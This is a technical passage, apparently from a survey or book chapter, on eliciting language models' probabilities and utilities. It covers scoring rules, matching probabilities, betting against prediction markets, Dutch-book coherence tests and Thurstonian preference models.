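The error shrinks when the stake is small compared with what the agent already has. If the square-root agent has savings of 100 and thinks of the ticket as an addition to them, then √(100 + *c*) = 0.7 × √101 + 0.3 × √100, and *c* is just under 0.70. But nobody knows what savings, if any, a language model thinks it has when a prompt offers it points. The experimenter also cannot assume that the error has the same direction for every model. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted a model of risky choice to several systems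 and found that GPT and Gemini were more risk-averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek strongly sought risk.

### The quadratic scoring rule

A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster according to the reported probability and what then happens. Under a *strictly proper* rule, a forecaster who maximises expected payment does best by reporting exactly what they believe. The obvious rule of paying *r* if the event happens and 1 − *r* if it doesn't, where *r* is the report, is not strictly proper because it rewards exaggeration. Someone with a belief of 0.8 would average 0.68 by reporting 0.8 but 0.8 by reporting 1.

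The quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, is the standard example. It pays 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. For a forecaster with belief *p*, the expected payment is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*) × [1 − *r*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *r* = *p*. The incentive is weak, though. A report that is wrong by ten percentage points costs an average of one cent when the maximum payment is a dollar.

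The argument again assumes that utility is linear in the payment. For an agent with another utility function *u*, write *x* for the payment if the event happens and *y* for the payment if it doesn't. Setting the derivative of expected utility to zero gives

*r*/(1 − *r*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*u*′(*x*)/*u*′(*y*)],

where *u*′ is the extra utility from a little more money. The odds in the report equal the odds in the belief multiplied by a ratio of utilities, and the report alone cannot separate the two. With square-root utility, *u*′(*x*)/*u*′(*y*) = √(*y*/*x*). A belief of 0.8 has odds of 4, and the equation balances at *r* ≈ 0.74. There *x* is about 0.93 and *y* about 0.46, so the ratio of utilities is 0.70, and 4 × 0.70 = 2.8, which is also 0.737/0.263.

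An agent that lowers its report from 0.8 to 0.74 gets about 3 cents less if the event happens and about 9 cents more if it doesn't. This costs less than half a cent on average, which a risk-averse agent will accept to improve the worse outcome.

| Belief | Price of a free ticket | Report under the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
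| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The ticket prices are always too low, while the quadratic reports are biased towards one half, which is harder to notice. An agent with a belief of 0.7 would price a ticket on the event at 0.49 and a ticket against it at 0.09. An experimenter who asked for both prices would see that they sum to only 0.58, not 1. Under the quadratic rule, the agent would report 0.65 and 0.35, which do sum to 1.

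### Making the utilities cancel

The trouble comes from comparing payoffs of different sizes, so most remedies use only two outcomes: the subject either wins a fixed prize or doesn't. Anscombe and Aumann's matching probability works this way. When the subject is indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a known chance *m*,

*p* × *u*(prize) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(nothing) = *m* × *u*(prize) + (1 − *m*) × *u*(nothing),

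which simplifies to (*p* − *m*) × [*u*(prize) − *u*(nothing)] = 0. As long as the subject wants the prize, *m* = *p*, whatever the shape of the utility function. Probability weighting cancels as well, if the subject distorts known chances and its own beliefs in the same way.

The subject also has to believe the stated chance. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) gives a test for this that generalises Ramsey's coin. An agent that does not care which of *n* tickets carries the good prize considers the lottery fair, so it believes that holding *k* tickets gives it a *k*/*n* chance of winning the prize. The test works even for risk-sensitive agents, because every option is a gamble.

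Seven choices locate the point of indifference to within a percentage point if the first tests 50 per cent and each later one halves the remaining range. A person who worked out the procedure could give false early answers to get better lotteries later, but a language model can answer each question in a fresh conversation, where it has no earlier answers to exploit.

Karni, in *A Mechanism for Eliciting Probabilities* (2009), analysed a way to replace the list of choices with one report. The subject reports *r*, and a computer draws a number *X* evenly between 0 and 1. If *X* is below *r*, the subject wins the prize if the event happens. Otherwise the subject wins it with probability *X*. The report therefore acts as the point at which the subject switches from the event to the lottery. The total chance of winning is

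*r* × *p* + (1 − *r*²)/2,

which is highest at *r* = *p*. Economists often call this a BDM mechanism, after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) used a version with a $5 prize to measure confidence, though only for its human participants.

Karni's mechanism also gives subjects no reason to answer wrongly on purpose when they are asked how confident they are in their own answers. Under the quadratic rule, a subject who is 60 per cent sure of the best answer expects 0.76 from choosing it and reporting that confidence honestly, but would get 1 by choosing an answer they know is wrong and reporting zero confidence. If the payment for the confidence report is large enough, they gain by answering wrongly. Under Karni's mechanism, doing this lowers the chance of the prize from 0.68 to 0.5. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025)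 explains that the expected payoff rises with the subject's confidence, so the subject still wants to choose the answer most likely to be right. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) proves a similar result for a second-stage question, in which people say how sure they are that the probability they just reported is within three percentage points of the correct one.

Another remedy keeps the quadratic rule but uses the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. A score of 0.84 gives an 84 per cent chance of the prize instead of 84 cents. Expected utility is linear in the chance of winning even when utility is not linear in money, so the truthful report is again best. Economists call this the *binarized* scoring rule.

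In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Theo Offerman, Joep Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) keep the payments unchanged and correct the reports afterwards. A subject first reports probabilities under the quadratic rule for events with known chances, such as dice rolls. If the subject reports 0.74 for a known chance of 0.8, the experimenter converts a later report of 0.74 about an election into a belief of 0.8. The experimenter doesn't need to know whether utility or probability weighting caused the distortion.

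### What the remedies still assume

All these methods can fail if the subject already stands to gain or lose from the event. Kadane and Robert Winkler examined this problem in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988). For example, a shareholder with square-root utility thinks a merger has an even chance. She will have 9 if it goes through and nothing if it fails. The experimenter offers a prize of 16. If the merger goes through, the prize takes her from 9 to 25, which raises her utility from 3 to 5. If the merger fails, it takes her from 0 to 16, which raises her utility from 0 to 4. A bet on the merger therefore raises her expected utility by 0.5 × 2 = 1. A lottery with a known chance *m* can pay off in either case, so it raises her expected utility by *m* × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4) = 3*m*. She is indifferent between the two at *m* = 1/3, although she believes the merger has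 a probability of 1/2.

The bet now has four outcomes instead of two, because winning the prize after a merger differs from winning it without one. Her choices resemble those of the husband who needed money more if his wife died. Karni's mechanism and payment in tickets would give the same wrong answer, because they rely on the same comparison. A language model owns no shares, but a user might give it the role of a trader who does, or ask it to bet on whether its own earlier answer was right. The experimenter would then have to show that the model wants the prize equally whether or not the event it is betting on happens.

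Subjects also need to understand much less to choose directly between two bets than to respond to a scoring formula. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested the binarized rule on people in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). Participants who received information about the incentives reported less truthfully, and their reports shifted systematically towards the centre. When participants chose among the sets of chances that the rule generates, most did not pick the theoretically best one. A rule can therefore be proper in theory and still distort the reports of people who try to respond to it.

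Ambiguity aversion affects matching probabilities more directly, because one bet has a known chance and the other does not. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested almost always preferred a known 50/50 gamble to one with unknown chances, far more often than people typically do. Such a model might have a matching probability of 0.4 for both an event and its opposite. Asking about both would reveal the problem but not what the model believes. Offerman's correction has the same weakness, because it assumes that reports about elections are distorted in the same way as reports about dice. Another weakness is that a language model told that a chance is 80 per cent may just copy the figure, and the calibration would then find no distortion to correct.

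Every scheme needs a subject that wants the prize, and Herrmann and Levinstein's objection to paying language models applies to lottery tickets as much as to cash. Training is different because rewards there do alter the model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes scoring-rule research as the study of which reward functions honest forecasts maximise. A developer could train a model with such a function, but that would change the model whose beliefs the experimenter set out to measure. A scoring rule described in an ordinary prompt might have no effect. An experimenter could check this by describing the improper rule that scores a report of *r* as *r* if the event happens and 1 − *r* if it doesn't. A model that responded to the scores would move its report to 0 or 1, while one that kept reporting 0.8 would just be giving its stated probability.

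### Betting against a prediction market

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extensive betting experiment on language models. The experiment used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended, and each had at least 100 human forecasters. The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and small versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

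The researchers first measured each model's confidence in two ways. They asked it to write a probability, and separately had it answer only "T" or "F" and compared the probabilities it gave those two tokens. Then they gave the model an imaginary $100 and the site's probability for the same question, which served as the market price. They told it to form its own estimate, compare this with the price and bet on Yes or No to maximise either a linear or a logarithmic utility.

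Pal and colleagues specified the utility function, which made it possible to calculate the best bet. With linear utility, a model that thinks Yes is underpriced should stake its whole $100 on it. With logarithmic utility, a model whose belief *p* is above the price *q* should stake the fraction (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of its money on Yes, a formula called the Kelly criterion. At a price of 0.454, a model with a belief of 0.554 should stake 0.1/0.546 of its money, or about $18. The formula can also be used to infer a belief from a stake. A $10 stake on Yes at the same price would imply a belief of about 0.51, if the model had adopted the logarithmic utility.

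Most models' bets were far from what their measured confidence called for. With logarithmic utility, most did worse than two crude strategies, never betting and betting as if every event had an even chance. Models also often bet on the side that their own probabilities weighed against. A model bets consistently if it picks Yes when its probability is above the market's and No when it is below. No model bet consistently more than 79 per cent of the time under any condition, and the GPT models bet against their own probabilities more than half the time.

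The choice of side is the more informative result because it doesn't depend on how well a model sizes its bets. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain it either. A risk-averse bettor stakes less but has no reason to prefer the side with the worse expected return. A risk-seeking bettor might prefer that side if it were a long shot with a large payout.

Pal and colleagues tested whether the models could handle this kind of problem by having them bet on a fair coin that the market had mispriced. The strongest models, GPT-4o and both Gemini models, bet perfectly, even though one of the worked examples in the prompt was wrong. The example gave a stake of $13.30 on No for a belief of 0.15 and a market price of 0.25, but the Kelly formula gives $40. GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Llama always chose the right side but sometimes bet the wrong amount. Gemma chose the wrong side in two of four cases, so its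 results on real questions are weak evidence of its beliefs.

The results do not show whether the models ignored their beliefs or had different beliefs when they bet. The researchers measured confidence before revealing the market price, and the "T or F" version did not allow reasoning, whereas the betting prompt did. A sensible forecaster might move towards the price after seeing it. That would shrink the bet but not reverse it, because an estimate that moves only part of the way stays on the same side of the price. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the models don't update so sensibly. All but GPT-4o predicted diabetes less accurately after seeing a patient's full record than when they had seen only a random selection of the measurements. A model that reacts to new information like this might well move its estimate past the price and reverse its bet.

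The sample betting prompt may have contributed. Its one worked example ends with a bet on Yes, and a model that imitated the example would bet on Yes whatever it believed. The models mostly picked the same side under linear and logarithmic utility, with correlations of about 85 to 90 per cent. Pal and colleagues conclude that the actions were consistent with each other but not with the measured beliefs. A stable belief that neither confidence measure captured could explain this, but so could a stable habit of betting on one side.

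A simpler test in the paper shows that the results depend considerably on how confidence is measured. The researchers told models that their answers might be wrong and recorded whether the models stuck to those answers. A model should stick to its answer more often when it is more confident, and a score of 1 means that it always did. Llama scored 0.04 on average when the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities, but 0.59 when they took it from how often 100 repeated runs gave the same answer. Pal and colleagues accept that poor methods of extracting confidence may have produced some of the inconsistencies they report.

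*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models with better-calibrated token probabilities, meaning ones that more closely matched how often events happened, tended to bet further from those probabilities. The rank correlations were −0.46 and −0.25. Neither was statistically significant, since with only seven models a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in size to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The data support the paper's milder conclusion that well-calibrated reports do not necessarily lead to consistent actions.

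Yamin and colleagues object that Pal's team had no formal account of when beliefs and actions should correspond. The models Pal's team tested are also old by now. Smolin and Wilder tested newer models on other decisions and found that stated probabilities were fairly good measures of belief, especially in the most capable models.

### Stakes in play money

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) let models choose their own stakes without telling them how to size a bet. Six language models each answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three others, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, then predicted whether each answer was right. They saw the question and a short description of the model that answered it, but not the answer. In the control condition they only predicted "yes" or "no". In the betting condition they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency,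 LLMCoin, at even odds, from a starting balance of one million. Each predictor ran each condition three times, which gave 5,400 predictions per condition.

Betting made little difference to accuracy, which was 81.5 per cent with stakes and 79.1 per cent without, a gap that chance could explain (*p* = 0.089). But larger stakes went with better predictions:

| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct |
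|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco concludes that the stakes signal confidence in a way that a plain yes or no does not. This seems right if the stakes are used only to rank the predictions, at least for the largest bets. But converting a stake into a probability requires knowing how the model sizes its bets. At even odds, a model that only maximised its expected winnings would put as much as it could on its surest predictions, and the stakes would not distinguish a belief of 0.9 from one of 0.99 unless money ran short. A model with logarithmic utility and a single bet to make would stake a fraction 2*p* − 1 of its money on a prediction it believed with probability *p*, or 10 per cent for a belief of 0.55. Under that rule, a stake of less than a thousandth of the bankroll would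 mean a belief barely above one half, yet the models were right in 74 per cent of such cases. Either they were much too cautious about these predictions, or they were not sizing their bets this way.

Some of the stakes did not depend much on the question. In the first round of one run, Qwen bet one coin on each of its 150 predictions, and these make up about a sixth of the smallest bets. Stakes were also limited by the bankroll. In the first round, each model had only a million coins to divide among 150 bets, so its average stake could not exceed 6,667 coins. By the end, the average bankroll had grown to 6.7 million, and accuracy had risen from 75 to 87 per cent as the models learned which of the others were weak. The models could therefore bet more as their predictions improved, so part of the pattern in the table may reflect changes over the rounds. Comparing stakes within each round would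 show how much.

Todasco did not collect stated probabilities, so we can't tell from the study whether a model's stakes matched the probabilities it would have stated. He describes the study as a small pilot, run by hand through web pages, and suggests replacing the even-odds bets with probability forecasts under a proper scoring rule.

### Matching probabilities on language models

Neither experiment removes the influence of utility. Pal and colleagues told the models which utility to use and had to trust that they used it, while Todasco did not specify one. Matching probabilities would avoid the problem, but as of October 2026 no published study appears to have used them to measure a language model's belief about a real event.

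In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, which tested what probabilities models take words like "likely" to mean. The model chose between two chances of winning the same sum, one given as a percentage and the other described only in words. They varied the percentage to find the point at which the model picked each option half the time. For example, if it chose the percentage option in 40 of 100 runs at 60 per cent and in 70 of 100 runs at 70 per cent, linear interpolation would put the meaning of the phrase at about 63 per cent. They did this for 14 phrases, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely".

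The half-way point, where a language model chooses each option equally often, is useful because the model's answers vary from run to run. In a random utility model, this point marks indifference whatever the size of the noise or the value of the prize, so the experimenter doesn't need to know either. A tendency to choose the first option would still shift the result, so the experimenter would have to present the options in both orders.

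An experimenter could adapt the method to events by changing only the wording. For the kidney patient, the options could be 100 points if a laboratory test finds disease, or 100 points with a stated chance. Neither option decides the patient's treatment, so the harms of a miss and a false alarm don't affect the comparison. The experimenter could also repeat the choice with 10 points and with 10,000. The value of the prize should cancel, so the switching point should stay the same. If it moved, the experimenter could not read it as a belief.

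## Testing whether a model's probabilities fit together

Bets and scoring rules work only if the subject values the prize. Without offering a prize, an experimenter can ask a model for several probabilities and check whether they fit together. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the chance that a Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, for the chance that somebody else does. It gave 50 per cent and 55 per cent. Stated probabilities are *coherent* if at least one probability distribution fits them all. No distribution fits these two, because they add up to 105 per cent instead of 100. The experimenter can see this without knowing the election result or the model's preferences.

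### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. If each stated probability is the price at which the model will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 when the event happens, a trader could sell Gemini both election tickets for a total of 1.05 and pay out exactly 1 whoever won, for a guaranteed profit of 0.05.

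Coherent prices rule out a Dutch book. If a probability distribution fits all the prices, every ticket is worth its price on average under that distribution. Any combination of bets therefore has an average profit of zero, so it can't make money in every outcome.

The proof that incoherent prices always allow a Dutch book is geometric. Each possible outcome determines which events happen, so it can be written as a list of ones and zeros. A coherent forecast is an average of these lists, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. In the election the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the straight line between them. Gemini's forecast, (0.5, 0.55), lies off the line. The set of coherent forecasts has no dents or holes, so a flat boundary can always separate it from a forecast outside it. The direction at right angles to that boundary gives the trader's stakes. In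 the election, the trader sells equal amounts of both tickets. Every possible outcome lies on the far side of the boundary from the forecast, so the trader profits whichever one occurs.

Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that a model's probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, can be made against them. Searching for a Dutch book therefore tests every consequence the laws of probability have for the answers collected, while checking that an event and its complement add up to 1 tests only one. Suppose a model gives each of three rival candidates a 40 per cent chance of winning. No two of these figures add up to more than 1, so a check on pairs finds nothing wrong. But a trader can sell the model three tickets, each paying 1 if its candidate wins, for a total of 1.2, and will have to pay out at most 1.

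### The largest guaranteed profit

A trader can multiply the profit from a Dutch book by raising the stakes, so a useful measure has to cap the total staked. Write *p*ᵢ for the stated probability of event *i* and *b*ᵢ for the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let *E*ᵢ(*ω*) be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *ω* and 0 if it doesn't. The largest profit that a trader can guarantee per unit staked is

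*L* = max over *b* of [ min over *ω* of Σ *b*ᵢ × (*E*ᵢ(*ω*) − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. In the election example, the trader does best by selling half a ticket on each event, which guarantees a profit of 0.025.

*L* is also the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any single probability. Changing Gemini's answers to 0.475 and 0.525 makes them coherent and moves each by 0.025. If some coherent forecast lies within a distance *d* of the stated probabilities, then no bet gains more than *d* on average per unit staked under that forecast's distribution, so the trader cannot guarantee more than *d*. By the minimax theorem from game theory, the trader can always guarantee the smallest such *d*, so this *d* equals *L*.

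Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this program to forecasts of stock returns. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation the next day, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one standard deviation, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833, so a ticket on the combined event is priced 0.0334 too high relative to the separate tickets. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each separate event and sells a third of a ticket on the combined one. If either event happens, the trader collects a third and pays out a third. Otherwise no ticket pays. The trader keeps 0.0334/3, or about 0.011, in every case. The nearest coherent forecast raises each of the first two probabilities by about 0.011 and lowers the third by the same amount.

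### Fifteen models forecast stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days, with two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025. The prompt listed a stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and omitted the company's name. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four bins, with edges at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Excluding the impossible and certain events, four bins give 14 events: four single bins, six pairs and four sets of three. They asked the model each question in a fresh session.

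GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent of the 15 models. A trader betting against it could guarantee an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The guaranteed profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The model gave its answers to four decimal places, so rounding could account for no more than 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.199. On an average stock-day, at least one of its answers would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell between these two.

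More coherent models also tended to forecast better. Andrews and Sarkar measured forecasting error with the Brier score (here the mean squared error, so lower is better), and the rank correlation between this error and the guaranteed profit was 0.91. But the errors ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the profits varied by a factor of about 100. The data could separate 101 of the 105 pairs of models by coherence, but only 32 by accuracy. Several models' training data also ran past the forecast dates, so it may have included some of the outcomes.

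### Asking questions separately and together

The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, which had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. When the researchers added 16 questions about combinations of two stocks' returns, such as whether both would fall slightly, the average guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024. Some increase is expected, because a trader can ignore the new events, so adding them can't lower the guaranteed profit.

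To allow for this, Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight events, four about a single stock's return and four about combinations. In the "linked" sets, some of the combinations added up to one of the single-stock events, and in the "dispersed" sets they did not. The linked sets allowed about 0.001 more profit, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of about 0.002. A linked set has one more equation that the answers can violate, so the result shows that the model violates these equations too, but not that thinking about combinations makes its other answers worse.

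Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced it, but pairing events with looser logical connections increased it. Averaging five answers to each question helped only slightly, because 95 per cent of the answers were identical in all five runs.

Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast on questions about politics, business and technology. They tested whether the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1, whether a model ever rates a harder threshold as more likely to be met than an easier one, and whether it gives two descriptions of the same event the same probability. In separate chats, for almost every combination of model and rule, the model broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro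 failed in 10 per cent and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. The researchers counted every discrepancy, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness, so noise may explain some of the failures. But some failures were large. In separate chats, Gemini gave an 80 per cent chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90 per cent chance that it would close below $140.

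Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a common representation that persists across conversations. The results fit that conclusion, but consistent answers within one chat are weak evidence of a settled belief. A model that can see its earlier answer of 50 per cent only has to subtract it from 100 to get the probability of the complement. Separate chats are a better test because the model has no earlier answer to match. Andrews advises keeping the model in the same role throughout, since it isn't clear that its answers as a weather forecaster and as a novelist should agree.

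Even in the same role, a model's coherence depends on the rest of the prompt. Giving GPT-OSS-120B the number of past returns in each bin made its answers more coherent, but instructing it to count the returns itself made its answers much less coherent, perhaps because its counts differed between sessions. Adding a news headline about the company also reduced coherence.

Andrews and Sarkar then added notes that should not have affected the forecast, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the seven notes increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note that the user felt optimistic and one that the user's gut feeling was a probability of around 70 per cent.

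The gut feeling is a doubtful example of irrelevant context. The same note accompanied every question, so the user thought an event 70 per cent likely in one session and its complement 70 per cent likely in another. Suppose that without the note a model would answer 0.3 for the event and 0.7 for its complement. If it moves a quarter of the way towards the user's figure each time, it will answer 0.4 and 0.7, and a trader can guarantee a profit of 0.05. A sensible forecaster who gave the hunch some weight would do the same, because the two sessions contained different evidence. The mention of coffee is a better example because it provides no evidence about the event.

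### One event, two descriptions

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies the economists' *law of one price*, which says that identical goods should sell at the same price, to language models. A model should give an event the same probability however the question describes it. If two descriptions get different probabilities, and these are used as prices for bets on the event, a trader can buy the bet at the lower price and sell it at the higher one. The payouts cancel, and the guaranteed profit per unit staked is half the difference between the prices.

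Gemma, for instance, gave a 20 per cent chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but only 10 per cent when Filbry and colleagues asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures". Someone betting against Gemma could use this difference to make a sure profit of 0.05. The laws of probability apply to events, so they don't apply to Gemma's numbers if it assigns them to descriptions instead.

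The two descriptions must mean the same thing. In one pair, Qwen 2.5 gave a 70 per cent probability that courts would "block" certain restrictions on postal ballots and a 60 per cent probability that they would "strike down" those restrictions. Both answers may be reasonable, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

Dragonevskiy tested small open models and read their probabilities from the first token of each answer. The typical incoherence was close to zero within a single question format. When a yes-or-no question in Russian was paired with a true-or-false question in English, the average guaranteed profit was 0.15 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.02 for one with 3 billion and 0.06 for one with 7 billion. The largest model was coherent within a format partly because it was almost certain of nearly everything. Probabilities of 0 and 1 can fit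 together perfectly even if they have little to do with what the model has reason to believe. These results come from one author's tests of small models, have not been peer reviewed, and may not hold for larger models.

Dragonevskiy also offers an explanation for such failures. Suppose half the writers in a model's training data assert a claim, half deny it, and a writer's style correctly indicates their side 75 per cent of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.75 after a passage in one style and 0.25 after a passage in the other. Both figures are correct as predictions of what the writer will say. But if the model used them as prices for bets on the claim itself, someone betting against it could make a guaranteed profit of 0.25 per unit staked. Training on more text of the same kind would not change this. Chat models receive further training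 that could reduce the effect, so it is an open question how much of their incoherence it explains.

### Coherence as a sign of accuracy

If coherent models are usually more accurate, a coherence test could help to judge forecasts long before anyone knows the outcome. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) explored this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten checks on models of that time. Across forecasters, failures of one check on conditional probabilities correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A good score on that check is therefore little evidence of accuracy. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed it on 58 per cent of the questions from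 prediction sites, where failing meant being at least as inconsistent as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its complement 0.6.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair forecasts by asking a model several related questions and reconciling the answers. The repaired forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but not reliably more accurate. A theorem that Dragonevskiy extends from earlier work by Predd and colleagues shows that moving a set of incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set (now measuring distance by squared differences) lowers their total squared error whatever happens. In the election, moving from 0.5 and 0.55 to 0.475 and 0.525 lowers the total by 0.00125 whoever wins. But if the Democrat wins, the first answer becomes less accurate. The repaired forecaster returned only the answer to the original question, and the theorem doesn't guarantee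 that any single answer will improve.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested newer models on the law of total probability. Suppose a model judges from a news source's record that the source is careful with probability 0.7, and gives a reported claim a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. When asked directly, the model should then give the claim a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from such calculations by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, even though the models received each question separately. In all seven models, larger gaps between the direct and calculated answers went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two different answers to the same question can't both be right.

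Potash asked the questions in three wordings, which separated unstable answers from stable disagreement. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, or about six percentage points near an even chance. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers should shrink them. Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, so asking again would not remove them.

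Probabilities may also fail to fit together because of how researchers extract them. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. When they took the two probabilities from the first token of each answer, the sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.293. When the model wrote its probabilities out, the average difference was 0.122. By the first-token measure, the model gave "no" the higher probability for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A tendency to answer "no" would produce that pattern even in a model with coherent beliefs.

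### Bets that no model accepted

A model can pass the test and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent. Experiments that compare stated probabilities with decisions also show that a model's probabilities can be coherent even when it doesn't act on them.

Strictly, a Dutch book consists of bets at odds the agent has accepted, but no model accepted a bet in these experiments. The researchers turned stated probabilities into prices and calculated what a trader would have made. Gemini might well have refused to pay 1.05 for two tickets that together return 1. It might also have had separate prices for buying and selling, like the bettors Smith described. If it would buy each election ticket only at 0.45 or less and sell only at 0.60 or more, the trader could not guarantee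 a profit. The calculated profit therefore measures how far a set of statements is from coherence. The linear program doesn't use utilities, so a model that desperately wanted to win and one that was indifferent among all outcomes would get the same score if they wrote the same numbers.

Offering the tickets for real, one per session, would turn the test into a choice-based probe, but the agent's prices would then depend on its utility as well as its beliefs. The risk-averse agent with square-root utility, for example, would sell tickets on and against an event for a combined 0.58, although its beliefs, 0.7 and 0.3, are coherent. A trader who bought both would collect 1. An experimenter who saw only the two sales could not tell whether the agent had incoherent beliefs or disliked risk.

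## Measuring utilities from comparisons and gambles

Just as coherence tests examine stated probabilities without involving utilities, comparing outcomes is meant to measure utilities without involving beliefs. Suppose an experimenter asks a model to choose between getting a kayak for certain and getting a coffee mug for certain. Each option has one outcome with probability 1, so its expected utility is the utility of that outcome. The choice then seems to show which outcome the model values more, whatever else it believes.

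In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons to estimate utilities for 23 language models from before 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama models of several sizes. Researchers still apply the procedure to newer models.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two at a time as options A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only a one-letter answer. They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times in the other, then used the 20 answers to estimate how likely the model was to choose each outcome.

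Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, but by default the procedure uses only about 9,000 of them. It starts with random pairs and fits a first set of utilities. It then favours pairs whose fitted utilities are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons. Comparing outcomes with very different utilities, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, would add little information.

The model gets neither of the outcomes it compares, so Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as measuring stated preferences. The answers may not show what motivates a model to act. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* found that the prospect of a preferred outcome did not make newer models write better.

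### The Thurstonian model

Since the answers vary from run to run, the researchers fitted a random utility model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In a *Thurstonian model*, an outcome *o* has no fixed utility. Each time the agent considers it, its utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *μ*(*o*) and variance *σ*²(*o*), and the agent picks the outcome with the higher draw. If the draws are independent, the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

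Pr(*x* over *y*) = Φ([*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)]),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

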